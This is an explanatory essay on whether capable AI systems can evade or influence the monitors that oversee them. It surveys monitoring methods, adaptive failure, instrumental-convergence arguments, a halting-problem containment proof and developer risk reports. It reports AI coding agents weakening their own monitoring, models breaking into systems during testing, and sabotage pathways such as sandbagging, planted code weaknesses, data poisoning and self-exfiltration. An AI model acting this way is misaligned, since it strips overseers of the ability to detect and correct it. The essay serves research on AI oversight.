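# Can a capable AI system evade or influence the monitors that constrain it, and how strong is the concern?

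## What monitors do, and what it would mean to evade or influence one

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code, with little human input. Most agents today are large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text) that developers have connected to software tools. An agent asked to repair a website might read the code, edit a dozen files, run the tests and put the new version online within an hour. Agents can also browse the internet and work with other agents. People may use them in settings that include critical national infrastructure, finance and AI safety research, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government).

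An agent with that much freedom can do harm, and developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). Some of the harm would come from mistakes, and some from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not want. So developers use monitors, which are people, programs or AI models that watch an AI system and can raise an alarm or block an action. Oversight is the broader term for everything people do to know what an AI system is doing and to correct it, including tests before release and investigations after something has gone wrong.

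All of this helps only if the monitors work on the system they watch. The question is whether a capable AI system could evade or influence its monitors, how likely that is, and how much an unlikely failure should affect the design of oversight.

### Who watches, and what they can see

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so developers have handed most of the reading to other AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments were already using AI monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that by November 2026 such monitors, often built from a developer's own models, had become the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*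 (2026) describes a stack that starts with detectors on the model's internal computations, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further round of automated investigation and, finally, human responders.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, sorts the evidence monitors can read into four kinds: external actions, written reasoning, internal activations and the messages agents send each other.

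Actions are the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the emails it sends. They are the most solid evidence, since an agent can only cause harm by acting, but they do not always show what the agent is trying to do. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring actions alone as a baseline that works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Deleting a customer database is obviously incriminating, but a monitor could examine a small flaw in a thousand lines of otherwise good code and mistake it for ordinary work.

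Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that current models produce while working on a problem. Some tasks are so hard that a model cannot solve them without writing down certain steps, which lets a monitor read a plan before the agent acts on it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. However, the text does not record everything the model computes, and the model's actions can differ from the plan the text suggests. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this reasoning but say that the method misses some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does.

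Internal activations are the numbers a model produces internally as it runs. A monitor can read them with a probe, a small program trained to recognise a particular pattern in them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in the result. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues say simple probes are starting to enter everyday use, but consider the more ambitious methods too immature for safety-critical work.

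When several agents share a job, the messages between them matter because the planning is spread across many conversations and handoffs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. A reviewer may understand every message and still be unable to tell what the group did.

Researchers use the term "monitorability" for the degree to which a monitor can catch a system's misbehaviour from the evidence the system leaves. It depends on the system as much as on the monitor, because even a very good monitor is not much use if the system leaves it nothing to read.

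### Watching, blocking and timing

Some monitors only keep a record and perhaps raise an alarm. Others can block an action, so that it goes through only if the monitor allows it. Developers often run both, alongside measures that are not monitoring, such as sandboxes (closed-off computing environments that limit what an agent can reach). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists training for good behaviour, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring separately. A claim that "monitoring works" may refer only to detection, and a monitor that detects every harmful action may not prevent any of them.

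The timing of the review matters just as much. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes people setting an agent's task and permissions before it starts, watching it while it runs, and auditing it afterwards. OpenAI disclosed a system of the last kind in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the system read the company's coding agents' sessions, including their reasoning, after they had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review can use the whole session as evidence and can lead to a fix before the next session, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

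Review before an action can stop the harm, but it has to be quick, and every false alarm, meaning a harmless action that the monitor flags, immediately delays legitimate work. Setting the monitor to flag less reduces these interruptions but raises the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag. Even a correct alarm must be raised and acted on in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied established industrial safety methods to a typical coding agent inside an AI company and found, among other things, that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective.

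### Evasion and influence

Suppose an employee is stealing from a company, and its auditor looks closely at any payment above a certain size. If the employee keeps every false payment just below that size, the auditor finds nothing despite doing an honest and competent job. Similarly, an AI system evades a monitor when it takes a harmful action in a way the monitor does not catch, without changing the monitor itself.

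The employee could also influence the auditor by giving a plausible story about an odd payment, by becoming a friend so that awkward questions are harder to ask, or by offering to help write next year's checklist. Similarly, an AI system influences a monitor when it changes the monitor's judgments, reports or actions, or how the monitor is built. Influence is in one way more serious than evasion, because an auditor who has come to trust the employee may approve whatever follows, whereas an evaded monitor still catches other things.

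AI agents now write much of the software at the companies that build them, including some of the monitoring software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that oversight stops being an independent safeguard if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later watch AI systems. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that coding agents had weakened the monitoring around them during routine work, for reasons the company could not yet explain, as Zorz reported in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

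### Random and adaptive failure

A random failure is a miss that does not depend on what the watched system is trying to do. Smoke detectors fail this way when their batteries run down or, occasionally, because a sensor was faulty from the start. The fire does not cause these failures, so a manufacturer who tests ten thousand detectors can estimate fairly well how many will fail in people's homes.

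A tax cheat, by contrast, chooses what to hide by thinking about what inspectors check, so the inspectors' success rate on last year's returns may be a poor guide to next year's, especially if their methods have become known. A miss of this kind is an adaptive failure, meaning that it occurs because the watched system has adjusted its behaviour to the monitor.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the difference. Take a monitor with a miss rate of 5% and a harmful project that needs three separate actions, any one of which would give it away. If the misses are random, and independent from one action to the next, the chance that all three slip through is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose the agent's behaviour has adjusted so that all three actions are of the sort the monitor misses. The chance is then close to 1. The monitor is the same in both cases and so is its measured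 miss rate. (A similar problem arises when developers multiply the miss rates of several monitors that may share a weakness.)

Adaptive failure can happen even when the system doesn't know about the monitor or want to beat it. An example comes from digital evolution, in which small computer programs copy themselves with random changes and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop the programs in an experiment from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while, then began to climb anyway. The test environment always presented the same inputs, and the surviving programs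 were ones that stopped copying when those inputs appeared but copied quickly elsewhere.

Ofria then made the test inputs look like the normal ones. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because programs now did only some of the time the tasks that sped them up. A program that did these tasks half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying speed down each line of descent in the real environment, and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

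The programs in that story evaded the filter without any intent to do so. The filter removed programs that looked fast on the test, so the only fast ones left were those that didn't look fast. Training a language model can work in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a flag from a monitor lowers the score, good behaviour and unflagged bad behaviour both avoid the penalty and score the same. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists training against a monitor among the ways a model's reasoning becomes less monitorable. It also gives some reason for optimism, since an extra stage of training improved monitorability in all three kinds of degraded model tested.

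Some monitorability may be lost even when training involves no monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the written reasoning looks like. Better base models could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. UK AISI's tests suggest the same.

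### Capability, disposition and opportunity

Detectives ask about means, motive and opportunity, and the question about AI monitors splits up in much the same way. Capability is whether the system could evade or influence its monitors if its behaviour turned that way. Disposition is whether its behaviour would in fact turn that way. Opportunity is whether the setting would let it succeed: what the agent can reach, how fast anyone reviews its work, and whether a monitor can block. As a rough formula,

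P(undetected harm) = P(disposed) × P(capable, given disposed) × P(the setting allows it, given both).

No factor can exceed 1, so the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If good evidence showed that even a willing and able system would get through a given setting only once in a hundred times, the product could not exceed 1%, regardless of the system's internals. That is why security engineers like to work on limiting opportunity. For example, UK AISI tightened its agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring after an incident in its own testing, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

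These factors are not fixed. A more capable system finds openings where a weaker one would have found none, so an estimate of opportunity made with last year's model may be out of date. Disposition is hard to test because a system that recognises a test may behave differently in one. Given what happened in Ofria's experiment, disposition has to mean a tendency in behaviour, with or without anything like a motive behind it. Arguments that seem to rest on one factor also often depend on another. Google DeepMind's safety case was about capability, but the outside reviewers objected that it also assumed oversight at least as strong as human employees face, which they thought optimistic. People who check alerts tire of them and come to trust the machine, and the volume of AI work is likely to outgrow the number of people available to check it.

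### Where the worry comes from

The concern long predates language models. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had watched programs learn to beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that human criticism of a machine may come long after it is relevant. People can stop a machine only if they learn in time what it is doing, and with a fast enough machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

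That argument requires the machine to be fast, but not cunning. Wiener's second argument is closer to influence. People want machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as slaveholders wanted slaves to be, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

Half a century later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) whether limiting what a machine can do would solve the problem. They examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. Such a system has almost no opportunity for evasion because it has so little behaviour to hide, but it can still influence whoever reads its answers and decides what to do about them. The three researchers found considerable difficulties even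 with this design, and judged it probably safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous. Today's agents can do a great deal besides answer questions.

Views on this fall into roughly three groups. Some people believe that no monitor will work against a sufficiently capable system, so monitors' success with current systems is poor evidence that they will work on future ones. Others think the risk is low today, but that developers should have to argue for that conclusion in public and let outsiders check it. A third group sees an ordinary engineering and security problem, to be handled as banks handle fraud, with restricted access, overlapping safeguards and continual fixes.

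## The case that no monitor holds against a sufficiently capable system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, are the best-known defenders of the view that no monitor will work against a sufficiently capable system. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that "it" means superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans, and that the claim covers only systems built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques.

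The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a similar view about monitoring specifically. In *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2023) argues that nobody can accurately monitor advanced AI, and gives more than a dozen reasons, from human reaction times to the limits of computation.

Put together and applied to monitors, the argument runs like this:

1. A system that pursues a goal treats whatever stands in the way, including a monitor, as part of the problem it has to solve.
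2. A more capable system finds ways for the monitor to fail that the monitor's designers did not list.
3. One success may be irreversible, in which case nobody gets to repair the monitor and try again.
4. So a monitor that is good enough for weaker systems gives no assurance about stronger ones.

### Constraints as part of the problem

MIRI's *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, illustrates goal-directed behaviour with the chess program Stockfish. If an opponent blocks one of its plans, Stockfish switches to another, although it has no feelings about the game. MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that yield a particular long-term outcome. If such a system has to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. MIRI doesn't think developers can simply train this persistence away, because it also makes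 an agent useful on long tasks.

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why oversight would be an obstacle for a system whose goal has nothing to do with oversight. It is the idea that very different goals give an agent reason to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008, in a talk transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He imagined a chess program that its makers also want to play checkers, which needs some way to weigh one game against the other. He expected advanced systems to turn such weightings into an explicit measure of what they are trying to achieve, and then to protect that measure from change.

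Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two of these aims, continuing to exist and keeping the same goal, bear directly on monitors because an alarm could lead to shutdown or retraining. An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, and a reason to avoid retraining because it is more likely to act on that goal in the future if it still has it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence, a conclusion that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has examined using decision theory.

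Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word, pointing out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans. His example also shows a gap in the argument. People file their returns partly because someone checks, so the tax office is an obstacle they plan around, and for most of them the best plan is to comply. A goal-directed AI system might reach the same conclusion about its monitor. Bostrom even describes cases in which an agent has reason to change its own goals and let others verify the change, because nobody will make a deal with it otherwise.

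Philosophers have also questioned the reasoning behind convergence. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support it. Even if the thesis is sound, it only gives a system reason to take the monitor into account. Whether the system complies or evades depends largely on how likely evasion is to work.

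### Failures nobody listed

MIRI again uses chess to argue that evasion would work. It quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, as saying that humans have no chance against a chess program running on a laptop, and that the world is a larger chessboard. MIRI thinks the real world is worse for the defender because it allows many more kinds of moves, so people could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack and still miss most of the possible ones.

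Speed makes this harder. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. That comes to about two hundred years of thinking a week, against a monitoring team that has had one week. (Physical experiments would take longer, as MIRI acknowledges.)

Programs with no intelligence also provide some support for this premise. Charles Ofria had to redesign his filter for self-copying programs twice because the programs that survived were the ones it missed.

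Yampolskiy argues that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones, but not the other way round. One piece of evidence is a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that someone who trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the model's code. The proof concerns a human saboteur, so we can infer little from it about how often ordinary training hides behaviour this well, but it does show that reading all of a system's code doesn't guarantee understanding the system.

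Much of Yampolskiy's paper, however, is about "monitorability", the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities before they appear, rather than about catching harmful actions. Monitorability is high when one can correctly predict, for every input the system might receive, which capabilities might result. Yampolskiy gives the example of GPT-4, which could play chess and write programs without explicit training in either. Such surprises are a problem for developers deciding which monitors to build. But a monitor can still detect a harmful action, such as deleting a customer database, even if it can't predict which capabilities a model will develop.

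How much greater capability helps a player depends on the game and the starting position. Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a child can learn a safe reply to every move and draw against any opponent, including a superintelligent one. In chess, a decent club player should beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts without its queen and both rooks. Monitors can have similar advantages, since the developer chooses what the agent can reach, may be able to read its reasoning, and can pause it at any time. MIRI's argument is strongest for a system with wide access to the world, and weaker for one that can only propose changes to a single piece of software.

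### When one success is enough

According to MIRI, a superintelligent system could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work. Defenders of computer networks say the same about attackers. How much this advantage matters depends on what happens after a failed attempt.

Suppose each attempt has a probability *s* of succeeding and a probability *c* of failing in a way that makes people notice and shut the system down. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the system can try again. If these probabilities stay fixed, the chance that the system ever succeeds is

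*s* / (*s* + *c*).

Suppose *s* is one in a thousand. If nobody notices failed attempts, *c* is zero and eventual success is certain. If people notice 1% of failed attempts, the chance of eventual success falls to about 9%, and if they notice 90%, it falls to about 0.1%. So a monitor that is good at catching failed attempts removes most of the benefit of trying many times.

MIRI would object to the fixed probabilities. It expects a superintelligent system to conceal what it can do and wait until it can strike decisively, leaving few clumsy attempts to catch. It also points out that shutting down one dangerous system doesn't stop a less careful developer from building another.

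The claim that failures are irreversible is easier to accept for some failures than for all of them. Engineers can repair most of the failures that monitors miss today, sometimes with great difficulty, by restoring the database or taking down the bad code. A failure is irreversible in MIRI's sense if it leaves people unable to respond at all. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not intervene soon and aggressively, but that figure assumes that a misaligned system would win. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether it would win as one of three questions they leave open, along with how hard alignment is and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

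### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the time Before and the time After an AI becomes powerful enough that it could kill everyone and resist changes to its goals. Developers can run as many tests as they like Before, but the results have to hold After, when a failure may leave them no chance to try again.

The book's online supplement, as quoted in *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing an AI before it has power to choosing a dictator. You might first make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of your town, to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers might imitate the real situation in the laboratory, or read an AI's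 internal state to predict what it would do. Both methods rely on a theory of how the AI's mind works, and nobody can fully test that theory until the AI has real power.

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for when a system cooperates while it is weak, then suddenly stops once it is strong enough. Yampolskiy borrows a real example from two other researchers, in which Volkswagen programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests. The cars passed laboratory tests for years, until researchers measured their emissions on the road. It is encouraging that a different kind of check caught the cheat, but the cars had been polluting for years by then, and there may be less time to catch an AI system.

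The discussion in *A Non-Review* contains two good objections. One is that a new situation needn't be different in the ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The other comes from an alignment researcher, who expects developers to give a long series of AI systems the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager, with each generation having more chances to do harm than the last. To reach the manager's role unnoticed, these systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly at a stage when they do nothing else perfectly. The researcher instead expects visible failures that gradually get bigger, giving developers "many shots" at learning from them.

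The book's defenders answer that a capable system would see early misbehaviour as a poor strategy. They add that however many times developers improve their monitors, the final version still faces its first real test After. I find it hard to say which side has the better argument.

The researcher's point is a reason to doubt that several generations of systems would keep up a plot together, since each would have to care about its successors' success. It gives less reason to doubt a tendency that first appears when the opportunity does, because there would be no earlier sign of it. The pace of progress also matters. A commenter on MIRI's essay says its case depends on very fast progress, and that three years with near-human systems before superintelligence would make the outcome much harder to predict.

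### A proof that containment is impossible

The arguments so far are about what is likely, but *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) offers a mathematical proof. The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church studied in the 1930s.

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten finishes. A program that searches the whole numbers for an exception to a mathematical rule finishes only if there is an exception. The halting problem is to find a general method that takes any program and any input and always gives a correct answer about whether the program will finish.

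No method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes. Suppose someone had written such a method as a program called Halt. Someone else could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses Halt to check whether that program finishes when given its own text, and does the opposite. If Halt outputs "finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if Halt outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. Halt's output is therefore wrong when Contrary is given its own text.

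Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether running them would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I. You want to know whether T finishes on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something that definitely harms people.
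4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T finishes. So HaltHarm is harmful if T finishes on I, and harmless if T runs forever.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
6. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The paper defines containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise. This requires Harm, so containment is impossible too. To apply this result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including ones like HaltHarm.

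### What the theorem rules out

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. HaltHarm can be a very simple program, and the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs are safe. They doubt this confidence would carry over to superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot settle whether it would.

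The theorem rules out a procedure that is correct for every program. Yampolskiy (2020) in *On Controllability of AI* also notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. A monitor's task is easier in at least three ways.

A monitor can block every action it cannot verify as harmless. It will block some harmless actions as a result, but it won't need a perfect method for detecting harmful ones. The paper's definition of containment excludes this approach because it requires the monitor to allow everything harmless, so a monitor that accepts false alarms can fall outside the theorem. A monitor that blocks everything would never miss a harmful action, but it would also make the system useless.

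A monitor can check one particular system, and a problem with no general solution can still be solved in individual cases. The paper uses "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, to show how hard prediction can be. No general method can identify them. When the paper came out, mathematicians had not settled which five-state program was the champion, but in 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was the leading candidate, which runs for 47,176,870 steps.

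A monitor can also set a time limit. Nobody can always tell whether a program will ever finish, but running it for a million steps shows whether it finishes within that limit. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) builds on this to describe a system that always stops. A "judge" checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer, so the system releases only outputs the judge approves. An agent is harder to handle because it runs a model in a loop that may never end, so the paper adds a counter that forces it to stop.

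The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge that classifies a harmful output as harmless will approve it every time. So their design avoids the halting problem but leaves open whether a capable system could find outputs that the judge misclassifies.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite system is not enough if the system can rewrite itself. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds today will still hold after the next rewrite. In this argument, a more capable AI supervisor does not help because it would need checking too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can simultaneously be infallible, approve every safe system and run in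 a reasonable time.

To deal with that result, a developer could forbid the system to rewrite itself, or check it again after every change and reject any version that does not pass. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such containment methods exist, but says each one sacrifices some generality, speed or certainty.

Alfonseca and colleagues think limiting AI to what can be formally verified would sacrifice too much. They say formal verification works for narrow software such as train scheduling, but people would want superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, which don't fit within such limits. They may be right, but this is a claim about what people will want from AI and what they will give up for safety, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

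### How capable is "sufficiently capable"?

If "sufficiently capable" means "capable enough to beat any monitor", then the view is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about real systems. Some of its defenders come close to defining it this way. The book describes the time After as one in which a superintelligence must never try to kill us, "because it would succeed". Yampolskiy writes that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition". Such claims don't settle whether anyone will build such a system, or whether they would know beforehand that they had.

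MIRI also defines superintelligence without mentioning monitors, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Under this definition, the claim that no monitor would hold against such a system could be false, which makes it more interesting. But the claim needs further argument, because a system that outperforms every human might still be unable to defeat a monitoring arrangement that also includes restricted access, ordinary software and other AI systems.

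For every monitor, there may well be some possible system that could beat it, but this is easily confused with the stronger claim that no monitor holds. The first claim can be true even if developers always have a monitor good enough for the system they are actually running, as long as they keep improving it. The stronger claim requires that some system could beat every monitor people could build, or at least that monitors will fall behind and stay behind. Developers now often build monitors from their own latest models, so the monitors improve too.

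In reply, Yampolskiy warns that a monitor clever enough to understand an advanced system may itself be hard to understand and control, and could become a new source of risk. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI systems to align stronger ones. It also argues that developers who restrict a system to make it easier to monitor lose the reason for building it, because an AI buried deep underground without a network connection would be safe but useless. That is true of the buried AI, but milder restrictions can leave a system useful. For example, an agent that repairs software doesn't need to be able to send money.

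The argument depends mostly on the premise that a more capable system will find failures its designers did not list. Without that premise, a goal-directed system may do best by complying, and the irreversible success never comes. The premise is supported mostly by analogies with chess, arguments about speed, and cases in which much simpler systems slipped past a filter. These make it quite believable that a much more capable system *could* find such a failure, and that nobody could rule this out by testing weaker systems. They show that a good record with weaker systems is not sufficient assurance by itself, but they do not show that every monitor will fail.

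Researchers could learn more by measuring how a monitor's miss rate changes as the watched system becomes more capable than the monitor, and whether better monitors or tighter restrictions bring that rate down. The case for eventual failure would be much stronger if the rate rose steeply despite these defenses, and weaker if it stayed low across several generations of systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would still point out that all those measurements came from what they call "Before", when no system was yet capable enough to defeat human control.

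## The case that the risk is low today but should be argued for and checked

Some developers accept part of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) why it thinks its latest model is very unlikely to have dangerous goals. It warns against using the same argument to clear all its future models in advance, because the argument works only while each new model is much like one that people have already used widely without seeing warning signs.

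Anthropic also finds it very unlikely that today's models would arrive at a treacherous turn strategy without clumsier failures showing up first. This argument is similar to the "many shots" reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and both assume that failures get worse gradually.

People who hold this view assess only the risk from the systems they have now, publish their reasons, let outsiders look for mistakes, and repeat the assessment a few months later.

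### An argument that critics can take apart

In industries such as nuclear power and railways, operators write safety cases. A safety case splits the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check. Critics can then identify exactly where they think the argument fails. For example, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case singled out its assumption about human oversight.

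Anthropic had committed to writing something similar, an "affirmative case", once its models passed a certain level of capability. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early trial version for Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had met a risk target set in advance, when they were only describing how high they thought the risk was.

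The choice between the names "safety case" and "risk report" has a practical effect. If a safety case fails, the operator has no grounds for running the plant, whereas a risk report always ends in some rating, and readers have to decide whether it is acceptable.

Anthropic thinks its February rating fits whether it is read as the risk its systems add to the risk from everyone else's, or as the risk the world would face if all AI developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. The second reading matters because a developer could otherwise call its own contribution small on the grounds that its competitors are just as dangerous.

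### Eight pathways to harm

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the most elaborate argument so far. It covers models as they stood on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. Staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

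The threat is that a model with this much access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic names eight pathways:

1. holding back effort across safety research in general (often called sandbagging)
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. leaving hidden weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to use
4. poisoning the training data of future models
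5. copying itself out of the company's computers and operating on its own
6. running inside the company for a long time without permission
7. undermining research at other large AI developers
8. undermining decisions within major governments.

None of these is a catastrophe in itself, but several would damage oversight. The first two are also ways to influence monitors, because developers use safety research to decide how to build them.

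Anthropic does not think the list is complete. In February it called the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance about the unlisted ones. METR agreed in March. The blogger thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that if a company lists eight dangers and prepares for those eight, its success against them is little evidence that it can handle a ninth. The eight would be a fair test only if nobody had considered them while designing the safeguards. This argument applies MIRI's worry about unlisted failures to a much weaker system.

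The August argument also excludes honest mistakes such as sloppy code, which the February edition had included where the stakes were high. thezvi thinks they should not be excluded, because much of the harm in OpenAI's incidents this summer was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals.

### Three kinds of misalignment and three factors

Anthropic defines misalignment broadly, as any computation inside a model that could affect the output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. This includes computation that nobody can observe.

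The argument covers three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which there is reason to think exists. The other two are unknown, meaning there is no such reason. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown kinds count only if they are severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways.

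For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated.

The total is the sum of the three products. Anthropic fills in the factors with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
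| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Two further claims cover what this sum omits. The first is that the eight pathways are representative enough, and the second is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The formula resembles a split into disposition, capability and opportunity. The probability of occurrence mostly reflects the model's disposition, while the unmitigated fraction depends on what the model can do and what its surroundings allow. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs.

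Anthropic bases its confidence about known misalignment on what its models have done wrong. In February, the exceptions to good behaviour were mostly overeagerness and aggressive pursuit of goals that users had worded strongly. Anthropic thought the simple goal of finishing the task explained these exceptions well, without supposing a hidden one.

Anthropic argues that safeguards would probably prevent harms that people can still reverse, because a model would need many attempts, many of these would be monitored, at least one would raise an alarm, and people would then stop the rest. Frequent retries were much less useful in the *s* / (*s* + *c*) calculation for the same reason. The argument is weak if one success is enough, and Anthropic argues separately about pathways such as a model copying itself out. It also depends on people noticing the attempts, and thezvi points out that Anthropic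 missed break-ins by its own models during testing until it went back through old transcripts.

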